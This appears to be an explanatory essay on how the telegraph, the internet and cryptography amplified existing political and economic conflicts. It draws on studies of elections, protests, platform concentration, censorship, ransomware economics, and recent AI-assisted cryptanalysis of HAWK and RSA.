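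Undersea cables needed a lot of capital. In 1891 twenty-six companies with a combined capital of $200 million ran them, according to *The Submarine Telegraphs of the World* from History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications. Headrick estimates that about two-thirds of the world's cables were British around that time. Britain already had the largest navy and empire, so the telegraph amplified its lead. The telegraph also made other powers, including Germany in 1917, depend on British wires.

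### Telegraphed news and American voters

The economist Tianyi Wang studied whether faster news changed American elections between 1840 and 1852. Only daily newspapers could afford telegraphed news, and small-town weeklies copied it from them, so Wang measured each county's distance to the nearest daily with a telegraph link to Washington. A town without a telegraph could get fresher news because a line had reached a distant city. In Fayette, Missouri, for example, the Washington news in the weekly paper became ten days fresher between 1847 and 1848, as the network reached St. Louis, 120 miles away.

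Cutting that distance by 100 miles raised turnout in presidential elections by about 1.2 percentage points. The effect was larger in counties that had a newspaper in 1840, as one would expect if the news itself made the difference. Wang found a clear effect on House elections only after excluding counties where a party had run for president but not for the House.

Neither party gained a larger share of the vote, and members of Congress did not vote differently. In these results the telegraph looks like a strong amplifier, since more people took part in the same contest. The 102 small-town weeklies in Wang's sample also printed more about Congress, the presidency and the quarrel over slavery. The data stop in 1852, and within a few years that quarrel had destroyed the Whig Party and produced the Republican Party. Wang does not claim that the telegraph helped to cause this, and the study ends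 too early to have detected it.

### Whose best strategy changed

The Pony Express began carrying mail by relays of riders between Missouri and California in April 1860. It closed in October 1861, two days after workers completed the first telegraph line across the continent. Like the fast riders in the example of the two grain merchants, its riders sold a head start, and hardly anybody would pay for that once the telegraph was days faster. Customers still wanted the same thing, which is all that weak amplification requires. Strong amplification fails for the riders, and also for newspapers whose main advantage had been a well-informed correspondent who wrote long letters. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so editors now wanted bare facts quickly.

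Ministers, merchants and imperial governments mostly kept their old aims and rivals, but the telegraph changed the value of particular skills and positions. An envoy's judgement mattered less when a minister could send instructions to be carried out the same day, while a codebreaker's skill became much more valuable. Merchants gained less from guessing well about the Liverpool market and more from knowing when to sell ahead.

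At least one conflict was new in both its parties and its stakes. Before 1846 there was no national news service, so no editor could be shut out of one and nobody had to ask who should control it. Blondheim traces the resulting fight in Congress over regulating Western Union and the Associated Press, which lasted more than a generation. Futures trading is a more mixed case. Farmers already quarrelled with the middlemen who bought their crops, but now they also blamed low prices on traders who never handled a crop. In 1892 and 1893 the two houses of Congress each passed a bill to tax much of that trading out of existence, but they never agreed on a final text.

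## The internet: cheap publishing and organising

Most people could not afford to use the Atlantic cable, but the internet brought the cost of sending words abroad close to zero. In 1993 students at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, an early graphical web browser, and within a few years anyone with a computer and a telephone line could publish an article that everyone else online could read.

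The internet made it cheaper to publish to strangers and easier to gather people who already agree, and people often confuse the two. Gathering people means finding them, telling them where to meet and letting each of them see that others are coming. This made protests easier to organise, and governments soon found ways to respond. Cheaper publishing did much less to spread attention widely than people expected.

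### Why audiences stayed unequal

A reader still has only 24 hours in a day, so a million new writers compete for the same reading time. In *Voice, Equality, and the Internet* (2007), the political scientist Matthew Hindman used American circulation and traffic figures to check whether audiences had spread out.

| Audience | Share held by the ten largest |
|---|---|
| Daily newspapers in print | 19% |
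| News and media websites | 29% |
| The 200 largest newspapers in print | 30% |
| The same newspapers' websites | 42% |

The last two rows are the better comparison because the same staff wrote nearly the same articles for both. More than two-thirds of these newspapers had a smaller share of readers online than in print. A printed paper in Provo, Utah, had few local rivals, but its website competed with the *New York Times*.

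Very small outlets gained. Those ranked below the top 500 had 9 percent of print newspaper circulation but 21 percent of visits to news sites. Middle-sized outlets lost the most, a pattern Hindman calls the missing middle. A hobbyist with fifty readers was better off than before, but a regional newspaper could no longer rely on reprinting national news beside local advertisements.

Hindman's later book explains why the largest sites stay large. *Requiem for the World Wide Web* (Greenwell, 2019), a review of the book, describes an experiment that Google ran in 2000. The company showed randomly chosen users 20, 25 or 30 search results at a time. Searches in the 30-result group fell by more than 20 percent, because the longer page took half a second more to load. Speed depends on data centres that only a very large company can afford, and only a site with a great many users can run such experiments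 constantly. A small early lead can therefore grow. Campus Network, a social network that started at Columbia University in 2004, had blogs and discussions between profiles before Facebook did. It closed in 2006, after Facebook had raised more money and expanded faster.

Most of the most visited websites are platforms, which mostly publish other people's work. *The Web unpacked* (2024) estimates that about half of all web traffic goes to roughly 3,000 sites. Of the 116 most visited domains, 67 are platforms, and they receive more than 80 percent of the traffic to that group. Such a platform can carry a huge variety of writing while one company decides how to rank it.

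The newest American figures come from *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026). Ten platforms took 49 percent of desktop browsing time, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took 35 percent by itself. News sites took 2.5 percent, slightly less than AI chatbots and similar tools. According to PPC Land's *Gmail alone beats 300,000 sites as Alphabet takes 35% of desktop time*, the data cover 4,608 people who installed a browser extension between June 2024 and December 2025. Phones and work computers are excluded. Alphabet's 35 percent overstates its influence on public debate, because almost half of that share is Gmail, and an email provider has much less influence over what people read than a search engine does.

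Nielsen (2026), in *Change and continuity in who dominates the online attention economy*, calculates from the same data that the top ten platforms are more than twenty years old on average. None of them launched in the 2010s, and ChatGPT is the only one from the 2020s. Nielsen concedes that desktop figures miss the social apps of the 2010s, which people mostly use on phones, so the real turnover was higher. But no newspaper, broadcaster or telephone company is in the top ten, and Microsoft is the only company there that existed before the internet. The internet seems to have replaced the leading firms within about fifteen years and then mostly kept the new ones in place.

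Publishers came to depend on these companies much as inland editors had depended on the Associated Press. PPC Land reports that Google Search referrals to news publishers roughly halved between 2023 and late 2025. One likely reason is that Google now answers many questions on its own results page, so a publisher can lose readers without changing anything it does.

### Gathering people who agree

Hindman was sceptical about audiences but found a real change in organising. Howard Dean, a little-known former governor of Vermont, used the internet in the 2004 presidential race to recruit tens of thousands of previously inactive people as volunteers and raise money in small donations. Dean lost the nomination, but supporters scattered across the country had become worth pursuing because a campaign no longer needed a local office to find them.

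Protest depends even more on being able to gather people easily. Somebody who hates the government may still stay at home, because one more person hardly affects the outcome and the police can easily arrest a small crowd. Protesting makes sense only when enough others are likely to join. Phones can spread the news that makes people angry and also let them see that others will protest too.

### Phones and bad years in Africa

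If technology multiplies grievances, as Toyama's law implies, phones should have a large effect on protest where people have something to be angry about and little effect elsewhere. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) tested something very close to this for Africa from 1998 to 2012, when basic mobile networks were spreading across a continent with few landlines.

They divided the continent into small areas and compared phone coverage with the number of protests reported in the news. Coverage might follow wealth or urban growth, which could affect protest in other ways, so they used lightning as an instrumental variable. Lightning damages phone equipment, and coverage spread more slowly in areas with more lightning. Before mobile phones arrived, lightning had no connection with protest.

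According to their summary for Microeconomic Insights, a website about economic research, when economic growth falls by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rise by 8 to 23 percent more in an area with full coverage than in one with none. In good years phones have no effect. Reporters may hear about more protests where people have phones, which would exaggerate the result. But surveys that asked people directly whether they had protested gave very similar results. The surveys also suggest that information and coordination each account for about half of the effect.

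This is some of the best evidence for the amplification thesis in any of the historical cases, but it has another possible explanation. A recession gives people grievances, but it also leaves them with less paid work to miss, and the contest model predicts that people join a conflict when their other options get worse. Phones could be amplifying anger, or helping people with free time find a demonstration. Under either explanation, phones did not create protest where the economy gave people no reason for it.

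### A Russian social network

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had contributed to the protests. They couldn't simply compare cities with many and few users, because people who join a network early may also be more inclined to protest.

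The study uses VK's early history to address this problem. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, just after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first approved each account personally. Most early members were students who had overlapped with him there. Their friends and relatives at home then joined, and cities that happened to have sent more students in those years still had more users in 2011. The study uses the number of these students from each city as an instrument for VK use, and adjusts for the numbers who attended a few years earlier or later.

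Across 625 cities, 10 percent more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. Cities with more users also gave the ruling party more support, so VK doesn't seem to have increased protests by turning people against the government. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. News of the fraud was on both networks, but people can organise together only if they use the same one. VK also had an effect only above a certain level of use, as one would expect if each person waits for others.

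Enikolopov and colleagues (2023) later reported, in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, that their estimates had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the correct coordinates, the instrument hardly predicted VK use. Its strength on a standard measure, where researchers usually want at least 10, fell from 11 to 0.7. Enikolopov and colleagues attribute this to the adjustments for distance to Moscow and distance to Saint Petersburg, which were almost identical and so interfered with the calculation. When they use driving distances instead, the instrument predicts VK use again, and they say their conclusions stand.

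The comparison between student cohorts needs no correction. Cities that had sent more students in Durov's years were more likely to have protests, while cities that had sent more older or younger students were not. VK is the most obvious explanation, so the direction of the effect looks fairly secure, although the figure of 4.6 points does not. *Facebook Causes Protests* (Fergusson and Molina, 2021) supports that direction with data from many countries, where protests increased when Facebook became available in a language that people there spoke.

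### Mobile internet and trust in government

The basic phones in the African study could call and text. The next generation of networks, 3G, let people watch videos and use social media from almost anywhere. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined maps of 3G's spread with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times, and checked the results with the lightning method.

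In an average region, 39 percent of people gained access over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. Confidence in the local police did not change, presumably because people can judge them without the internet.

Guriev and colleagues found the loss of confidence only where the government did not censor the internet. Among those countries, the loss was larger where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, 3G raised approval. The same technology had different effects under different institutions, as the amplification thesis predicts. However, governments did not assign censorship at random, and people in countries that censor the internet may be less willing to answer pollsters honestly.

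The European election results are harder to fit into the thesis. Across 102 elections in 33 democracies, the spread of 3G in an average region reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Governing parties lost votes even when they were populists themselves. If 3G had only amplified unhappiness with the government, every opposition party should have gained. It seems to have favoured attacks on the whole establishment. Guriev and colleagues leave open why these worked better than ordinary opposition.

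### How autocracies adapted

Authoritarian governments could have kept the internet out, but most wanted its economic benefits. The political scientists Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød found in *Empowering activists or autocrats?* that the autocracies most determined to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet. The two also found no effect of the internet on movement towards democracy.

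Weidmann and Rød's later book looks at protests in autocracies. According to a review from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, it found that more internet access made protests less likely to begin but helped those already under way to continue and spread to other places. This would make sense if governments can spot and stop a few organisers early but struggle to suppress videos of a crowd that has already formed. Kris Ruijgrok, in *From the Web to the Streets* (2017), finds instead that internet use increases protest under authoritarian governments. Ruijgrok compares countries and Weidmann and Rød compare cities, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

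Chinese censors appear to have treated publishing and gathering differently. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. Posts about events that might bring people into the streets were especially likely to be removed, even when the writer supported the government, while harsh criticism of leaders was not. In an experiment published the next year, they submitted their own posts to 100 sites and found the same pattern. These findings describe the early 2010s, and the censors have probably become less tolerant of criticism since.

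The Chinese government also used cheap publishing. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimate that it fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year. The posts mostly avoided argument, although observers had assumed that the writers were paid to argue with critics. According to Privacy International's summary, *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public*, they changed the subject and praised the country and the Communist Party. King told the Harvard Gazette, in *Behind China’s viral curtain*, that the aim was to draw attention away from topics connected with collective action. When attention is scarce, a government can obscure a message by posting many others, without deleting it.

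The internet also made surveillance cheaper. In *Repression Technology*, Anita Gohdes (2020) studied killings by the Syrian government during the civil war. The violence was more often aimed at particular individuals where people had internet access, and more indiscriminate where access was limited. The internet helped the government's opponents find each other, but it also seems to have helped the government find them. Under the contest model, equal gains would have left each side's chances unchanged, but these gains were unequal because a government can read the messages of thousands of people who can't read its own.

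### What platforms reward

Most large platforms earn their money from advertising, so they promote whatever keeps people looking at the screen. Politicians, publishers and swindlers kept their old aims, but messages that hold people's attention became the best way to pursue them.

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that provoked comments and reactions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 on internal company documents in which European political parties complained about the results. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Although the party had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for its negative posts, its complaint is more believable than a boast would be, because it describes a change of strategy that the party said it didn't like.

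The evidence about news headlines is stronger because it comes from randomised tests. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to randomly chosen readers. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent. Tabloid editors had long known that bad news sells, but now editors and their competitors could measure within hours how each word affected clicks.

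Fraudsters gained from both cheap reach and precise targeting. In 2016 *BuzzFeed News* traced at least 140 websites about American politics to the town of Veles in what is now North Macedonia, where young people were inventing stories that supported Donald Trump. Most cared little who won but had found that such stories earned the most advertising money. Low costs and the value of American readers to advertisers gave people with no stake in the election a reason to publish stories about it.

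Platforms can also profit directly from fraud. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected fraudsters below that threshold. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. Even if the true figure is much lower, this policy gives Meta a reason to tolerate some fraud, and scam victims have no say in the company's rules.

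### Polarisation

The claim that social media has polarised politics can mean either that opinions on policy have moved apart or that supporters of rival parties dislike each other more. Two studies give some reason to doubt the claim. *Greater Internet Use Is Not Associated with Faster Growth in Political Polarization among US Demographic Groups* (Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2017) found that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least. The VK study found no sign of polarisation in Russia either.

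Experiments on whether social media polarises people have had mixed results. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' views on policy became somewhat less polarised, but their feelings about the other party did not clearly change, and they knew less about the news. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, showed more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third less like-minded content for three months and found no measurable effect on polarisation.

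More recent experiments changed the ranking of posts on X, formerly Twitter. In an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned users to either X's own ranking or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to X's ranking moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but their dislike of the other party did not change significantly. Switching the ranking off did not reverse the shift, apparently because people kept following the accounts the ranking had led them to.

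A feed can therefore probably change political attitudes a little within weeks, but this evidence falls well short of showing that platforms caused most of today's polarisation. However, the experiments would probably miss one of the likelier causes, a change in what politicians and editors publish. They alter what a few thousand people see, while politicians and editors go on writing for everybody else. If the Polish party was telling the truth, the ranking made its campaign harsher, and a user who leaves Facebook for a month still hears that campaign on television.

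### Old grievances and new intermediaries

People mostly used the internet to carry on old disputes about corruption, recessions and stolen elections. This fits weak amplification well, and the African study supports it directly. Strong amplification doesn't account for regional newspapers losing their position, or for companies that didn't exist in 1990 taking control of much of what people read.

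The internet also changed how movements are organised. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the organisers of the 1963 March on Washington needed months to gather a crowd, and that this work left them with an organisation that could plan its next step. An online movement can fill a square within days without having anyone who can change its tactics or agree to a settlement, even with a government that wants one.

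Nepal's 2025 protests combined an old conflict with a new kind of movement. In September, the government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, for failing to register with the authorities. Young people already angry about corruption and the wealth of politicians' children protested, and police killed 19 people on the first day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the protests continued, which suggests that the platforms were not the main issue. The prime minister resigned the next day. Protesters then discussed possible successors on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister.

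Brazil's dispute with X was different because the company itself was a party. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge blocked X across the country after it refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative there. The service returned in October, once X had complied and paid its fines. Courts and governments have long quarrelled with publishers, but in this case the judge needed the cooperation of a foreign company that could decide what millions of Brazilians saw.

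Such companies also face conflicting demands. A 2021 Texas law forbids large platforms to remove posts because of the opinions in them. A European Union law passed in 2022 requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create for elections and public debate. Before platforms grew this large, neither legislature had anything to regulate in this way, and now neither can set rules for them without affecting what people read in the other's territory.

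## Cryptography: cheap secrecy, privacy and extortion

A platform can rank or censor messages by their content only if it can read them. Encryption prevents this by scrambling a message with a secret number called a key. Governments and armies were the main users of encryption for most of its history. Computers then made strong encryption cheap enough for everybody. This gave private citizens some protection against surveillance and gave criminals a new way to make money.

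### The cost of a longer key

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. A key of n bits, each 0 or 1, has 2^n possible values, so every added bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A machine a billion times as fast would need more than 100 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

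This protection takes very little computation. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires about 40 percent more work to use, but it multiplies the number of keys an attacker must try by 2^128, a 39-digit number.

Cheaper computing favours whoever is keeping the secret. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper for everybody, a user can cancel the attacker's gain by adding ten bits to the key. Tullock's contest formula therefore describes cryptography badly, because it predicts that an equal fall in costs changes nobody's chances.

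The doubling rule applies only to attackers who try every key. A longer key doesn't help against a thief who tricks somebody into revealing a password or breaks into a phone where the messages are already unlocked. Mathematicians may also find a way to break the encryption without trying every key.

### Secrets between strangers

Symmetric encryption requires both people to have the key before they can talk privately. Diffie and Hellman pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that people had to send the key ahead by some secure route, such as a courier or registered mail. That was practical for an embassy but not for a shop with a million customers. A thousand people who wanted to talk privately in pairs would need 499,500 different keys.

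Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a key while an eavesdropper listened to everything they said. Hellman later said that Ralph Merkle deserved equal credit for the idea. The method works like this with very small numbers:

1. Anna and Ben openly agree to use the numbers 2 and 11.
2. Anna secretly picks 3, works out 2^3 = 8, and sends Ben the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 8.
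3. Ben secretly picks 4, works out 2^4 = 16, and sends Anna the remainder, which is 5.
4. Anna raises Ben's 5 to her secret power, 3. This gives 125, which leaves a remainder of 4.
5. Ben raises Anna's 8 to his secret power, 4. This gives 4,096, which also leaves 4.

Both now have the key 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 8 and 5, and could find the secret powers by trial and error because the numbers are so small. Nobody has published a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

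Diffie and Hellman also wanted an electronic equivalent of the written signature. RSA, which three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented in 1977, can provide one. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone can use that product to check a signature, but creating a signature is supposed to require the primes. A browser can use such signatures to check that it has reached a bank's real website.

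The user's advantage is smaller with RSA, because there are much faster ways to find a key's two primes than trying them all. The American standards agency, NIST, rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as roughly as strong as a 128-bit symmetric key. Matching a 256-bit symmetric key takes a 15,360-bit RSA key, which is slow to use.

Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had found the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. Private users could not benefit from these ideas while only governments knew about them, so publishing them was as important as discovering them.

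### Rogaway's claim and the export rules

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argues that cryptographic work is never politically neutral. "Cryptography rearranges power: it configures who can do what, from what," he writes. Sometimes it gives more power to a central authority than to the weak. Rogaway's example is identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address can serve as the public key. This is convenient, but a central authority issues all the secret keys and can read everybody's messages. Rosenbloom, in *Cryptography and Collective Power*, similarly finds that cryptography has both helped and hindered grassroots organisers.

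The claim is too broad to test easily, since a door lock also configures who can do what. It is more useful to ask whether encryption changed what a government could learn about people without their cooperation. Governments clearly expected it to. The United States classed strong encryption with weapons and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996.

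American software companies obeyed the export rules by selling weaker products abroad. The export version of the Netscape browser used 40-bit keys, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to recover a key in eight days. Companies complained that foreign competitors would take their customers, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephone users strong encryption while still letting the police decrypt their calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, to be combined when the police had legal authority to listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could keep the encryption and disable the police access, because the chip checked the access data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible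 values. Few people bought the phones, and the government soon gave up on the chip.

The government lost both disputes partly because its control had relied on equipment and expertise being scarce, and a free program replaced much of each. But business interests probably mattered as much as the mathematics. Online shops needed encryption to take card payments, so restricting it came to hurt a growing industry as well as anger activists.

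### Who controls encrypted messages

In 2013, when public-key cryptography was 37 years old, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing how much of the world's communication the agency collected. Rogaway considers the lack of an effective answer to mass surveillance a failure of the field. This lack is also evidence against a simple reading of the claim about power, because people could have protected their email with PGP but mostly found it too awkward.

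Far more people began using strong encryption when companies switched it on for them. By April 2016 WhatsApp had introduced end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the receiver hold the keys, for more than a billion users. A telephone company could let the police listen to calls without changing its service, but WhatsApp would have to redesign its product to give them similar access. This gave companies a larger part in a dispute that had mainly been between governments and the people they watched.

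In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying somebody else to open the phone. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to the encrypted backups of users around the world. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had dropped the demand. By October newspapers were reporting a new order, limited to British users.

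European governments also retreated, at least for a time. In November 2025, EU member states agreed to leave compulsory scanning of private messages out of their negotiating position on a law against child abuse images. By contrast, WhatsApp said in February 2026 that the Russian government had tried to block it completely and push its more than 100 million users towards a state-backed app.

Democratic governments have mixed incentives because they need secrecy too. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks, officials at the US cybersecurity agency advised people to use encrypted messaging. The FBI, however, had spent much of the previous decade asking companies for a way to read encrypted messages.

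Encryption has therefore changed the cheapest way for a government to read private messages. Copying traffic from cables yields much less than it did in Zimmermann's time, while breaking into phones, pressuring companies and blocking services are now more worthwhile. A state can still read a particular suspect's messages if it cares enough, so the change matters most to people whom nobody would spend much money to watch.

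### How extortion by encryption began to pay

Criminals can also use encryption to lock other people's files. An early form of ransomware arrived in 1989 on floppy disks presented as containing information about AIDS. Its author demanded that victims send $189 to a post office box in Panama. Because the program used symmetric encryption, specialists could work out from it how to recover the files. The police arrested the suspected author.

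Adam Young and Moti Yung explained in *Cryptovirology* (1996) why public-key cryptography would make ransomware much more serious. The program on the victim's computer needs to contain only the public key, which locks the files but can't unlock them. The criminal keeps the other key, so the victim can't recover the files by examining the program. They published this as a warning and discussed defences, but ransomware stayed a fairly small problem for more than fifteen years.

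Collecting the money was the main difficulty. A bank can freeze a transfer or tell the police who received it. Some gangs used prepaid vouchers, which worked for ransoms of a few hundred dollars but not for a million. Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in 2009, lets people send any amount abroad without a bank, and it uses digital signatures to show who may spend the money. So cryptography helped gangs both lock victims' files and collect the ransom. The US Justice Department cited an estimate that CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013 and accepted bitcoin, took $27 million in its first two months.

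Like a warehouse raid, a ransom attack is profitable if its expected gain exceeds its cost, but the gain also depends on the share of the ransom that the gang manages to keep. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 in wages, equipment and risk, and the ransom is $150,000. These numbers and the others below are invented.

| Method of payment | Victims who pay | Share the gang keeps | Expected gain | Does the attack pay? |
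|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | 50% | 10% | $7,500 | No |
| Cryptocurrency | 50% | 80% | $60,000 | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency | 25% | 80% | $30,000 | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency | 15% | 80% | $18,000 | No |

In this example, the encryption is the same in every row, and attacks become profitable only when the gang can keep the money more easily. They stop being profitable when fewer than about 17 percent of victims pay. As long as the share stays above that level, a drop can greatly reduce the gang's profit but gives it no reason to stop.

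### Why payments rose and then fell

The best official figures on ransomware payments come from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious payments from banks and other financial firms. In its 2022 analysis, FinCEN counted $416 million in ransomware-related payments in 2020 and nearly $1.2 billion in 2021. In its 2025 analysis, it reported $1.1 billion in 2023, 77 percent more than in 2022, and $734 million in 2024. The two analyses may not be exactly comparable, and both leave out victims who told nobody. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated worldwide payments of about $820 million in 2025, 8 percent less than its estimate for 2024.

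Ransomware payments rose partly because gangs divided the work. Some wrote the software and rented it to others, who broke into companies and shared the proceeds. Gangs also shifted their attacks from individuals to hospitals and large firms, which had more to lose from each day of delay. From late 2019 many gangs copied files before encrypting them and threatened to publish them, so a victim with good backups still had a reason to pay. Russia also lowered the gangs' risk, independently of the technology, by seldom prosecuting those that attacked only foreigners.

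The decline also has several plausible causes. In January 2023 the FBI revealed that it had spent months inside the network of a gang called Hive and had given decryption keys to more than 300 victims under attack. In February 2024 police from several countries seized the systems of LockBit, then the largest gang, and found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. A gang's income depends on victims believing its promises, so this discovery probably did more damage than losing some computers.

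Victims also got better at recovering by themselves. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, reported that 85 percent of its clients' cases ended in payment in early 2019 and 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Its clients aren't a random sample, but the fall is too large to dismiss. FinCEN's count of incidents hardly changed, from 1,512 in 2023 to 1,476 in 2024. The invented example shows the same pattern when the share of victims who pay drops from 50 to 25 percent. If that is what happened, the crime became less profitable but stayed above its threshold.

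### Taxes, police and exchanges

Encryption and digital money have weakened governments far less than some enthusiasts, including the physicist Timothy May, expected. Tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged 34.1 percent of their output in 2024, the highest on record. Encryption can hide a message about a salary, but the employer still reports the salary and usually deducts the tax. Governments can also tax houses and shops, which are even harder to hide.

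Cryptocurrency lets people hold money without a bank, which made it look like a better way to escape. But most users wanted to exchange bitcoin for dollars and were afraid of losing their keys, so they opened accounts at exchanges, companies that trade and store cryptocurrency for them. Courts can reach an exchange's staff and bank accounts. In 2017 an American judge ordered Coinbase, one of the largest exchanges, to give the tax authorities records on about 14,000 customers. Binance, the largest, pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking American anti-money-laundering law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

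Bitcoin also keeps a permanent public record of every payment. The record shows no names, but investigators can trace money to an account at an exchange, which often knows who owns it. When the operator of the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins in May 2021, the Justice Department recovered about 64 of them within a month. Such recoveries are exceptions because gangs have other ways to hide their money, but they reduce the share that a gang can expect to keep.

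The police adapted to encrypted phones in a similar way. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers, and read messages on the phones. The operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests by 2023. Criminals who had bought the special phones were using the same service and writing unusually frankly on it, which made a single successful attack much more valuable.

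### How AI weakened two systems

The user's advantage depends on the best attack that anybody knows, and nobody has proved that better ones don't exist. Estimates of what an attack would require can also change quickly, as they have for quantum computers, which would work on different physical principles. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that experts in 2012 thought breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take a machine with a billion qubits, its basic units. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million. No machine of that size exists, but NIST has already issued "post-quantum" standards meant to resist one.

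HAWK was a candidate for another standard of this kind. Its designers included researchers at Leiden, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK's security rested on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points. The scheme had survived two years of expert review when Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found a hidden symmetry in the lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and that the researcher supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to find a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

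The attack still becomes exponentially harder as keys grow, so doubling the key size would restore the old level of security. But HAWK's small keys were one of its main attractions, and its designers withdrew it (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). Nobody was using HAWK yet, and human experts had broken another candidate, SIKE, even more thoroughly in 2022. AI mainly changed the price of looking for a flaw and the expertise required. Checking an answer can still be slow. Anthropic says two researchers needed nearly a month to confirm another of Claude's attacks, on a weakened form of AES that nobody uses.

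In September 2026, researchers forged RSA signatures for 1,024-bit keys, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). RSA had been in wide use for decades, but keys of this length were already obsolete. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then had two AI agents repeat a forgery of this kind with the same algorithm. 凤凰网's *AI留给密码学的时间不多了* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that the earlier calculation took the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core, and that the agents cut this to 391 years.

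DeepMind's second result concerned breaking many keys together. After a large initial calculation, each further 1,024-bit number would take about a thirtieth as much work to factor as with earlier methods of the same type. The initial calculation is therefore worthwhile if the attacker has enough targets. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure against these methods. Keys of that size were also secure in September, when an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number, as Ivezic (2026) describes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

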